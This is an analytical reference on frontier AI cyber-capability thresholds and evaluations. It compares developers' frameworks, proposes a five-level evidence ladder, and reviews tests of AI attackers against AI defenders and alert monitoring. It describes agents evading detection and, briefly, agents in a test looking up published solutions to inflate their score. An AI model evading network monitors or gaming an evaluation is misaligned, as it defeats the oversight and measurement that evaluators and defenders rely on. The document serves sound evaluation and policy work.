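Phishing appears again in Meta's third cyber outcome, which covers large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. In these crimes, deception can cause the loss directly, as in payment fraud. The 2025 version covered only scams that AI automated from beginning to end. Version 2 covers scams that grow significantly because AI automates some combination of choosing victims, writing to them, building trust and moving money.

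Two of the skills Meta gives as examples for this outcome have little to do with writing: moving money through chains of accounts while avoiding money-laundering controls, and running tens of thousands of realistic fake accounts. A system with these skills would automate work that a system limited to phishing leaves to people. Meta evidently thinks that fraud, like network intrusion, is limited partly by steps other than writing the message, though the steps differ.

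### The other four developers

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was concerned about models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but it did not make this ability a fixed threshold. Examples included chaining zero-days, developing complex malware and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to investigating models with such skills, but it thought stricter safeguards might not be needed, partly because defenders could use the same skills. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with tiers of cyber risk, which take account of how novel, persistent and automated an attack is.

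Google DeepMind's threshold depends almost entirely on an estimate of harm. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Any skill could count, including phishing, if it raised the expected harm enough. The company's cost estimates for each stage of an attack are one way to compare skills, but someone still has to decide how much harm is severe.

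Amazon's definition is much narrower and does not include lateral movement. The model must enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. It must also offer more help than other public research or tools.

Of the six developers, only Microsoft mentions phishing at a lower level. It rates a model Medium if the model helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or social engineering by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets and planning, but doesn't carry out the attack itself. A model is rated High if it gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. It is rated Critical if it helps a beginner exploit major flaws, or helps a well-resourced expert carry out novel strategies against hardened targets.

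### A model that can only phish

The table applies the companies' published wording to two hypothetical models. The first can research any employee, write messages as well as the best human phisher and keep up a conversation, but can't exploit flaws or move between machines. The second can take over most company networks once it has a foothold, but can't gain one itself. The companies' own judgments might differ from those in the table, since much of the wording is open to interpretation.

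| Threshold | Phishing model | Lateral-movement model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably not | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Probably not |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Possibly | Probably |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | No | No |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Probably | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No | Probably, if hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Possibly | Probably |
| Amazon, Critical | No | No |
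| Microsoft, High | No (Medium) | Probably |

Meta's fraud outcome is the threshold the phishing model is most likely to cross. The model automates choosing victims, writing messages and holding long conversations, which are all on Meta's list. The main doubt is whether the losses would be large enough. Business email compromise already costs billions of dollars a year, and Meta considers only outcomes that would be impossible at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI.

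Its contribution to a network compromise is harder to judge. By Google DeepMind's cost estimates, a model that made reconnaissance and delivery free would cut an attacker's costs by a little over a quarter. Meta doesn't define "significantly less" cost, so it is unclear whether that saving would qualify. The case that it does would have been weaker against the company in Meta's 2025 definition, which had multi-factor authentication everywhere.

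The phishing model could also arguably be rated High under OpenAI's framework, whose definition of High covers any model that removes a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations. Phishing is the bottleneck for attackers who have too few footholds, and the word "including" in the definition implies that OpenAI's two examples aren't the only ways to qualify.

However, OpenAI handles persuasion risks outside the framework, through rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. The framework includes social engineering only as part of a long autonomous attack, in a category that OpenAI is still researching. The scale of harm also counts against a High rating. The FBI put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025, and they would have to grow more than sixtyfold to reach $200 billion.

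The phishing model would reach only Microsoft's Medium level, because High requires destructive attacks. Yet its phishing is far better than the simple phishing described at Medium. Someone who read only the ratings could think the model was a modest concern, when it might make payment fraud much more common.

### A model that can spread but cannot get in

A strict reading of the end-to-end requirement would exclude the lateral-movement model, because it can't carry out a whole attack. But criminals can get a foothold by other means, and the model would supply the skilled labour that a crew lacks when it has more footholds than it can use. The model therefore fits the opening words of OpenAI's definition of its High level better than the phishing model does, although neither of OpenAI's examples describes it exactly.

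Meta's change from requiring complete automation to requiring a substantial contribution matters more here. Both versions list privilege escalation and lateral movement among the techniques in an attack. A model that couldn't break into a network would have had difficulty reaching the 2025 Critical level, though it might still have reached the High level. Under version 2, such a model could make a substantial contribution however the attacker gained the foothold.

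The model could take over the freight company using passwords left on laptops and accounts with too many rights, without needing a new flaw, so Amazon's threshold would not cover it. A threshold limited to finding and exploiting flaws covers one important skill but leaves out another that may be just as dangerous.

The model might reach Microsoft's High level, which includes tactics and techniques other than exploits and malware. With it, a beginner who bought a foothold could cause the kind of disruption that previously required an experienced crew. Whether the model counts under Anthropic's older wording depends on stealth, because the relevant example is an extensive intrusion that is hard to detect. A noisy agent like those running on ARTEX would fit that example less well.

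### Two proposals for common wording

Most company frameworks use variations of two thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The first is whether a model can help people with little cyber expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is whether a system can carry out end-to-end attacks without human intervention. The lateral-movement model could meet the first threshold without meeting the second. The phishing model would meet the first only if its frauds counted as sophisticated attacks.

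The Forum also lists abilities that may indicate whether a model has reached either threshold, including attack planning, zero-day discovery and privilege escalation. It includes lateral movement under privilege escalation. The Forum recommends considering these abilities together, which would help with both test cases because a developer would notice a dangerous skill even in a model that couldn't complete an attack.

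The Forum observes that company frameworks concentrate on beginners and generally leave out how well-resourced groups would use AI, though such groups may do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. Several of the attacks reported in 2026 involved state-linked groups, so a test that measures only how much AI helps beginners could miss an important part of the danger.

The research non-profit METR offers a much more precise definition in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that doesn't necessarily reflect METR's own view of the ideal. The cyber tier covers a model that can autonomously carry out damaging attacks for no more than the cost of employing human experts. METR translates this into a 50% success rate on offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours.

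Models passed the numerical part of this test within a year. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reliably solving AISI's tasks of that length. But success on these self-contained tasks doesn't show that a model can do damage in a company's network. METR's number makes the tier easier to apply, but it also makes the tier depend heavily on which challenges are chosen.

### Berkeley's criticisms and the case for the thresholds

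Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley reviewed the industry's thresholds in January 2026, before Meta's change. They criticised developers for concentrating on novel, extreme attacks, such as compromising a fully patched company, and paying too little attention to common methods that AI could make more effective. The attacks of 2026 largely support this criticism, since agents got far by using old flaws and neglected systems.

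OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, while other safety measures deal with lesser harms. This is a fair reason for having a Critical level but a less convincing one for leaving out ordinary attacks, because thousands of them could together do as much damage as one extraordinary attack. OpenAI's High level partly accounts for this by covering the volume of existing attacks, and Meta has gone further by choosing a typical company as its target.

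Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They prefer probability estimates, which developers could update as evidence arrived. The Forum defends capability thresholds by arguing that risk-based thresholds, though the most direct, are difficult to apply reliably because estimates of future harm are so uncertain. It considers capabilities easier to test, and a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training.

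The Forum's defence is strong for now. Murray and colleagues compared estimates from human and simulated experts, and the two sometimes differed more than tenfold, so a developer who used either number as a cut-off would gain little from its precision. A release decision also needs a cut-off, even if it rests on a probability. Still, publishing a rough estimate with its uncertainty would let the public see whether a model was just below a threshold or far below it.

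Vague words are a more serious problem, because a developer can reach different conclusions from the same test by changing what it means by "significant", "meaningful" or "reasonably". The Forum concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and that this makes companies hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as best security practice. OpenAI and Irregular drew different conclusions about Astra and hardened targets, which shows that one undefined word can change the conclusion of an assessment.

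Developers have given two reasonable explanations for avoiding numerical thresholds. Meta said in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to give definitive numbers for uplift, and Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can adapt to different models while understanding is still developing. Some companies have tried numbers anyway. Magic, a developer of coding models, includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of discovering zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework set a threshold for models that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

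The last major criticism is that if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, no single step may look significant. Five successive models that each made attackers 20% more productive would together make them about two and a half times as productive. Amazon's comparison with other publicly available tools has this weakness if those tools include recent AI models.

When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks what attackers could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. The 2025 version of Meta's framework compared AI with "existing tools and resources", but version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that harm doesn't become acceptable merely because earlier models already made it possible. It is less useful for deciding whether one more release would change what attackers can do, so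 a developer also needs to compare a new model with the tools available now, including other AI models.

### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to assess whether a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier to begin or much more damaging. A model could do this, for instance, by automating the discovery of flaws. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

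The code lets companies set their own thresholds, but it requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's cyber levels end at Critical, so a developer with the same scale and a model like Astra, already at the top, would have to define a higher level.

Phishing could also come under a separate heading in the code, harmful manipulation, which covers the use of deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A model that manipulated ministers or chief executives would fit this description better than one that deceived thousands of ordinary clerks into paying false invoices, which might fit poorly.

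California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the law as METR quotes it, catastrophic risk involves a developer's model materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. One way a model can contribute is by carrying out a cyberattack, or engaging in conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

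The billion-dollar figure is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition, but the single-incident rule makes it harder to apply to fraud. Stealing $1 billion would take 25,000 diverted payments of $40,000 each, and a court might treat these as thousands of incidents. The oversight rule is also uncertain. The operator in Operation Snowball mostly sent messages such as "Go on", and lawyers could argue about whether that was meaningful supervision.

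## What evidence would establish each level of capability

To apply any of these thresholds, a developer has to decide what a test result proves. Writing a convincing email is no evidence that an AI can move laterally through a network, and taking over an undefended simulated network is only weak evidence that it could take over the network of a company whose staff watch for intruders. The table below lists five levels of capability and the evidence that would establish each. The ordering is original to this reference, and no developer or regulator uses it.

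| Level | What would establish it | What would count against it | What people wrongly take as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective spear-phishing only | More usable accounts than generic emails yield, in a randomised trial on employees at work | No advantage over generic emails in such a trial | Fluent messages, or high ratings from readers |
| 2. Exploiting known vulnerabilities on single systems | Repeated working exploits for flaws newer than the model's training data, with standard defences on | Failure on ordinary flaws despite good tools and a large budget | Crashes, or high scores on old flaws |
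| 3. Spreading from a given foothold through an undefended network | Repeated takeovers of several unfamiliar networks, with no route supplied | Stalling on different networks, however large the budget | Solved puzzles, or a takeover that follows an expert's plan |
| 4. End-to-end attack on a normally defended company | Confirmed success from outside at several ordinary companies whose staff respond to alerts | Regular containment before the agent reaches its objective | Takeover of a network without defenders, or the agent's own claims |
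| 5. The same against a hardened target, with new flaws | Confirmed success against a patched, closely monitored network, using flaws unknown to the software's maker | Repeated failure despite expert help and a large budget | A single zero-day exploit, or success on a "hardened" network that nobody defends |

The levels are ordered roughly by danger to a large company, and a system can skip some of them. AISI's cyber ranges start with the attacker already having access to the network, so a model can reach level 3 without being able to deceive anyone. It could even reach level 4 without phishing, by getting in through an unpatched server.

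### What each level requires

The field experiment at the German university comes closest to establishing level 1, because real employees received the emails at work, but it ended at the click. A complete trial would count the accounts that researchers could log in to despite multi-factor authentication. In the earlier example, generic emails yielded usable accounts from about 0.1% of employees and AI-written ones from 0.24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 14,000 people in each group, more than the freight company employs. The need for such large groups may be one reason phishing studies stop at clicks.

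A test of level 2 should use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and it should require the model to do something its access rights don't allow, such as run its own code. OpenAI's test on 20 recent browser flaws comes closer to this than most tests. But browser engines are unusually hard to exploit, so a model that fails on them may still be able to break into the freight company's neglected print server. Failing the test is evidence against level 2 capability only if the test includes the ordinary flaws that attackers use.

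Level 3 requires tests on several networks, because one network may happen to suit a particular model. The agent should receive a foothold and a goal but no map or list of tasks. One model that Mamun and colleagues tested did far worse when it had to plan the attack itself.

The best evidence for level 4 would come from companies that agreed to an attack but didn't tell their security staff when to expect it. The agent would receive only the company's name and an aim, and somebody else would confirm what it had reached. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites an experiment that partly meets this standard. An AI system called ARTEMIS did penetration testing on a real university network of 8,000 machines, about as large as the freight company's, and outperformed nine of ten human participants. But penetration testing is easier than reaching an objective while staff try to stop the attack.

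Level 5 combines abilities that testers have so far measured separately. Astra has chained new flaws in a browser and an operating system, and it has taken over a well-configured network from the inside. To demonstrate Level 5 fully, one system would have to find a new flaw, use it to enter a closely monitored network and reach its objective before staff intervened. Testers would also need to define "hardened" beforehand, or they could disagree about the result, as OpenAI and Irregular did.

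### From an undefended network to a defended company

In April 2026, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, which is almost exactly level 3. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

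Alerts could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 2% chance of triggering an alert that staff act on in time. An agent then has about a 52% chance of getting through all 32 steps undisturbed. If it completes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network, it would complete about 31% on this one. But an agent that experiments may take many risky actions for each step. With 200 such actions in total, each with the same 2% chance, it would get through undisturbed only about 2% of the time.

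These numbers are invented, and the chances in a real company are not independent, since staff who ignore one alert may ignore the next fifty. But the calculation shows why success on an undefended range, where an agent can try anything without consequence, is a poor guide to success at level 4. Noisy behavior on the range also doesn't show that an agent is incapable of stealth, since it might be more careful if instructed to avoid detection.

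Stealth may be improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular scored Astra and its predecessor, Sol, on short tasks that each test one skill. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These short tasks don't measure how well either model would hide during a long attack, but the scores are a reason not to assume that a model that is better at attacking networks is also better at evading detection.

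An agent at level 4 also has to get into the network by itself, by finding an exposed system or deceiving an employee, and then work out how it can use the first machine it reaches. At level 3, the testers have already done this work.

### Tests with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports the most detailed test with defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in every defended run. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Defending agents could change firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, reset passwords and isolate machines.

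On the two simpler networks, the attacker had an hour to collect hidden strings. The researchers tried placing a defender on one important machine, placing one on every machine, and giving a single defender control of all the machines. On the two more realistic networks, they measured how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender on those networks had a plan of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

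| Simulated network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 strings | 4 with one machine guarded, 0 with all guarded | Same |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 strings | 18 to 21 with one guarded, 0 with all guarded | 18 to 20 with one guarded, 0 with all guarded |
| Company, about 20 machines | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes | 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes |
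| Two organisations, about 15 machines | Both taken over in about 48 hours | No machines in 6 hours 53 minutes | No machines in 4 hours 39 minutes |

Guarding one machine achieved little, because the attacker could use a similar machine nearby. In these runs, the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the strings. The paper's headline range for attackers facing defenders, 0% to 55%, excludes these runs.

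A fair test of a defender has to check that the business can still operate. Guarding every machine stopped the attacker completely, in one case for $1.31 in model fees, but on the 30-machine network the defenders did this with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. If the freight company cut off all its servers to stop an intruder, it couldn't dispatch any lorries.

In the simulated company, the Opus defender reset all the passwords in the central directory but left the monitoring system's factory login unchanged. The attacker got into that system and found a new administrator's password in the logs. It still took almost three times as long as it had without a defender, and it controlled six machines instead of 11. But an earlier undefended run had also ended with only six, after some workstations crashed, so the defender may not have caused the whole reduction.

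The smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But the smaller model then left the most important passwords unchanged and locked itself out of its own computer. A test that measured only how quickly the defender raised an alarm would have wrongly ranked it above Opus.

The defended and undefended runs against the two organisations differed in length, which weakens what looks like the clearest win for defence. The undefended takeover took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs ended after less than seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. The Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The smaller defender's result of zero machines lost is not much better than the first undefended session, in which the attacker gained only three machines in a similar time,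 just over four hours. The researchers attribute the smaller defender's result mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were already in place.

These experiments show that active defence can stop an agent that would otherwise take over a network, but not how often it does, because most of the defended conditions seem to have had a single run. The attacker was also much weaker than Astra. A stronger attacker might succeed more often, although a defender built on the stronger model would improve too.

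### Tests that record alerts

AISI let several advanced models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, which had the same defences as the real ones. It reports that one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. This is weak evidence that the agents were stealthy, because a basic product may miss noisy attackers too, and AISI also runs more advanced monitoring.

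After testing Mythos Preview, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, protection on each machine and real-time incident response. The Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, but that range had only the protection on machines, not the real-time incident response. Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says the results don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

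An informative next test would run a range like Zero Energy with and without human defenders. Researchers could record when the first alert appeared, when a defender acted on it and what the agent had reached by then.

### How tests understate ability

A model can fail a test because the testers allowed it too few tokens. AISI's time-horizon tests cap each task at 2.5 million tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI said that lifting the cap would raise success rates so far that it could no longer calculate a reliable horizon.

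Faulty equipment can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one of the commercial training networks used in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because of dropped connections or software failures. Counting those runs as failures would measure the reliability of the equipment more than the ability of the model. The instructions can favour one model over another. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* developed the defender's instructions with Opus 4.6 and gave them unchanged to the smaller alias2-mini, which probably needed more explicit guidance.

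Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to talk a model into forbidden cyber work. Someone who tested Astra with these refusals in place might conclude that it was a poor hacker. The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Only the test done before adding them is useful for placing a model on the five levels.

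AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum because it thinks they could improve with better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### How tests overstate ability

Contamination can inflate a model's results during testing as well as through training. In the same commercial training network, a team of Opus 4.6 agents collected 19 of 27 hidden strings (70%), but the agents had looked up published solutions, and only 14 of the strings (52%) came from real attacks. Switching off the internet during a test, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents such lookups but can't remove solutions that the model saw in training.

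Planted flaws also make the search easier than it would be at a real company, where an intruder may spend days on a server with no useful weakness. The Frontier Model Forum adds that tests specify exactly what the model should retrieve, while a real attacker has to decide what is worth stealing. Zero Energy had no planted route, but the agents still had to recover one specific administrator's credential.

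Finally, a test without defenders counts a successful attack that is easy to detect the same as one that is hard to detect. This error is much more serious for levels 4 and 5 than for lower levels, which don't require the model to avoid detection.

Zero Energy may overstate how easily Astra could attack a monitored company and understate what it could do with a skilled operator. These errors don't cancel out, so it matters which one could overturn a given conclusion. Anyone claiming that a model can do something has to rule out leaked solutions and easy targets. Small budgets, bad tools and refusals are the main reasons a model might wrongly appear incapable.

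### Proving that a model cannot do something

One well-documented success is enough to prove that an attack is possible, but failures are much weaker evidence that it isn't. If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence, testers need 299 straight failures. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000 for one model on one network.

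Even 299 failed attempts are evidence only about the tools, budget and target tested. An attacker may write better software next month or find a company with a weakness that the testers didn't consider. Evidence of inability is most convincing when skilled testers have tried hard, with the model's refusals disabled and plenty of computing power, and can explain what stops the model. A model that repeatedly loses track of which accounts it controls has an identifiable limitation, unlike one that narrowly runs out of tokens.

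Developers sometimes act before a capability is confirmed because they cannot rule it out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary results for Astra and experts' assessments, and it did not claim that the model had reached the Critical level. It still restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added monitoring, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. The finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days later, and waiting for it would have left the model under weaker controls during that time.

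The reasoning resembles insurance. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model is Critical. They are worth their cost if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2.5%. A developer can reach that level of suspicion long before it has proof. The standard also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because they need evidence to avoid the safeguards. If safeguards were required only after proof, a company could avoid them by doing less thorough tests.

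But "cannot rule out" can delay useful defensive work with models that later prove harmless. It also becomes uninformative if developers apply it to every capable model, and the public may mistake it for a finding that the model is dangerous. The phrase works best as a temporary status that leads to better tests, as it did for Astra.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the field hasn't agreed on which combination would. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that many thresholds relied solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had weak links to real evidence. The five levels have the same problem unless testers say in advance which results would change their minds.

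### Trials of attackers with and without AI

A controlled uplift trial directly measures how much an AI system improves on what an attacker could do otherwise. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI system, while the other has only ordinary tools such as search engines. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Tests of a model by itself don't measure uplift because they don't show what the attacker could do without it.

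For lateral movement, each participant might receive a foothold in a copy of the same simulated network and have two days to reach a protected database. Researchers would compare how many people finished, how long they took and where the others got stuck. They should analyze beginners and experienced testers separately, because a model could turn beginners into competent intruders and still slow experts down.

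Trials that compare testers working with and without AI need many participants. If 20% finish the task without AI and 40% finish with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Skilled testers are expensive, and if a trial takes months to organise, the model being tested may be out of date before it ends.

Meta ran an uplift study on the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024. Its 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the model as well. Neither the experienced volunteers nor the others improved significantly with the model. Because everyone worked without it first, practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The result also provides little evidence about the agents of 2026, which can do most of an attack themselves.

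Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. This gap matters because nearly all the real attacks described earlier involved a person who chose targets or stepped in at difficult points. An agent that fails at level 4 on its own might succeed with ten minutes of advice a day from an experienced intruder. A trial could vary the amount of human help to measure how much each hour contributes, which is close to what limits a criminal crew with more footholds than it can use.

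### From ability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that even a perfect measurement of ability would not measure risk. In their account, a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard but covers only one factor in how often it will occur, which is whether the model works. It doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the model or what they will do with it.

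In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers. AI-written phishing emails meet the adoption criteria well but rate lower for damage, because they are not a new kind of attack and bring in few new attackers.

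Lukošiūtė and Swanda also draw a warning from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so subtly that a person sees nothing wrong but a computer misidentifies them. Researchers have written thousands of papers on them, yet in 2025 there were still no documented cases of criminals using the sophisticated versions to harm working systems. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask. An AI's skill at hacking tests could have turned out to be just as irrelevant to real attacks.

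In 2026, attackers adopted agents for exploitation and lateral movement, which largely resolves that worry for both. Tests have also improved. AISI now reports how long an attack takes and what it costs, both of which directly affect whether criminals would use the model. Test networks such as Zero Energy are also much closer to real targets than puzzles are.

We can't predict from a cost of $168 per takeover how many groups will obtain a capable model, which companies they will target or how much harm they will do. Attackers may also choose models other than those that do best in tests, as most ARTEX users in the FBI's analysis did.

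Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own case study has become less useful. It found only moderate risk from models that answer attackers' questions in a chat window. None of its 100 test questions covered initial access or lateral movement, and the models did not act on their own. The finding is reasonable for a chatbot that gives advice, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can work inside a network for 15 hours.

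### Where current systems stand

The placings below refer to models running without their developers' safeguards, as of early December 2026.

| Level | Systems that have reached it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spear-phishing | Small models as well as leading ones | High for getting clicks, moderate for gaining usable accounts |
| 2. Known vulnerabilities | Leading models and some cheap open-weight ones | Very high |
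| 3. Undefended network | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and both Astra models; Kimi K3 occasionally | High for small networks |
| 4. Normally defended company | Probably both Astra models, at some companies | Moderate |
| 5. Hardened target with new flaws | None confirmed | Low, because Astra may be able to do it |

Confidence at level 1 depends on whether effectiveness is measured in clicks or in usable accounts. In the German experiment, personalised emails from small models clearly won more clicks than generic ones, and stronger models should do at least as well. Any estimate of how many usable accounts such emails would gain is mostly guesswork.

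Level 2 is the placement we can be most confident in, because both tests and real attacks such as Operation Snowball support it. At level 3, models have repeatedly taken over The Last Ones, which leaves little doubt that they can take over small networks with planted weaknesses. It is less certain that the same models could take over a network of 10,000 laptops, where mapping alone could use up a large part of the budget.

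Level 4 is harder to judge. Zero Energy had stronger security than many ordinary companies, which suggests that the Astra models could take over some of those companies from the inside. They also have the exploitation skills to get in. But AISI told Mathur and other reporters that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace the people monitoring the network. Operation Snowball suggests that even a weak model, with a little human prompting, can sometimes get far at a company that has neglected its security. One case can't establish a success rate, though, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

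The evidence for level 5 is mixed, so "cannot rule out" is the right description for now. AISI saw the Astra models devise techniques it had not seen in earlier ranges, and cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, describes this as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. However, Irregular's tests found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Level 5 also requires a complete attack against active defenders, which the Critical rating does not.

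These placings could change quickly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI has found that they trail the leading models by four to six months, and Haigh expects them to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. AISI is more cautious because its comparison can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do, attackers will be able to run such a model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer won't be able to withdraw it.
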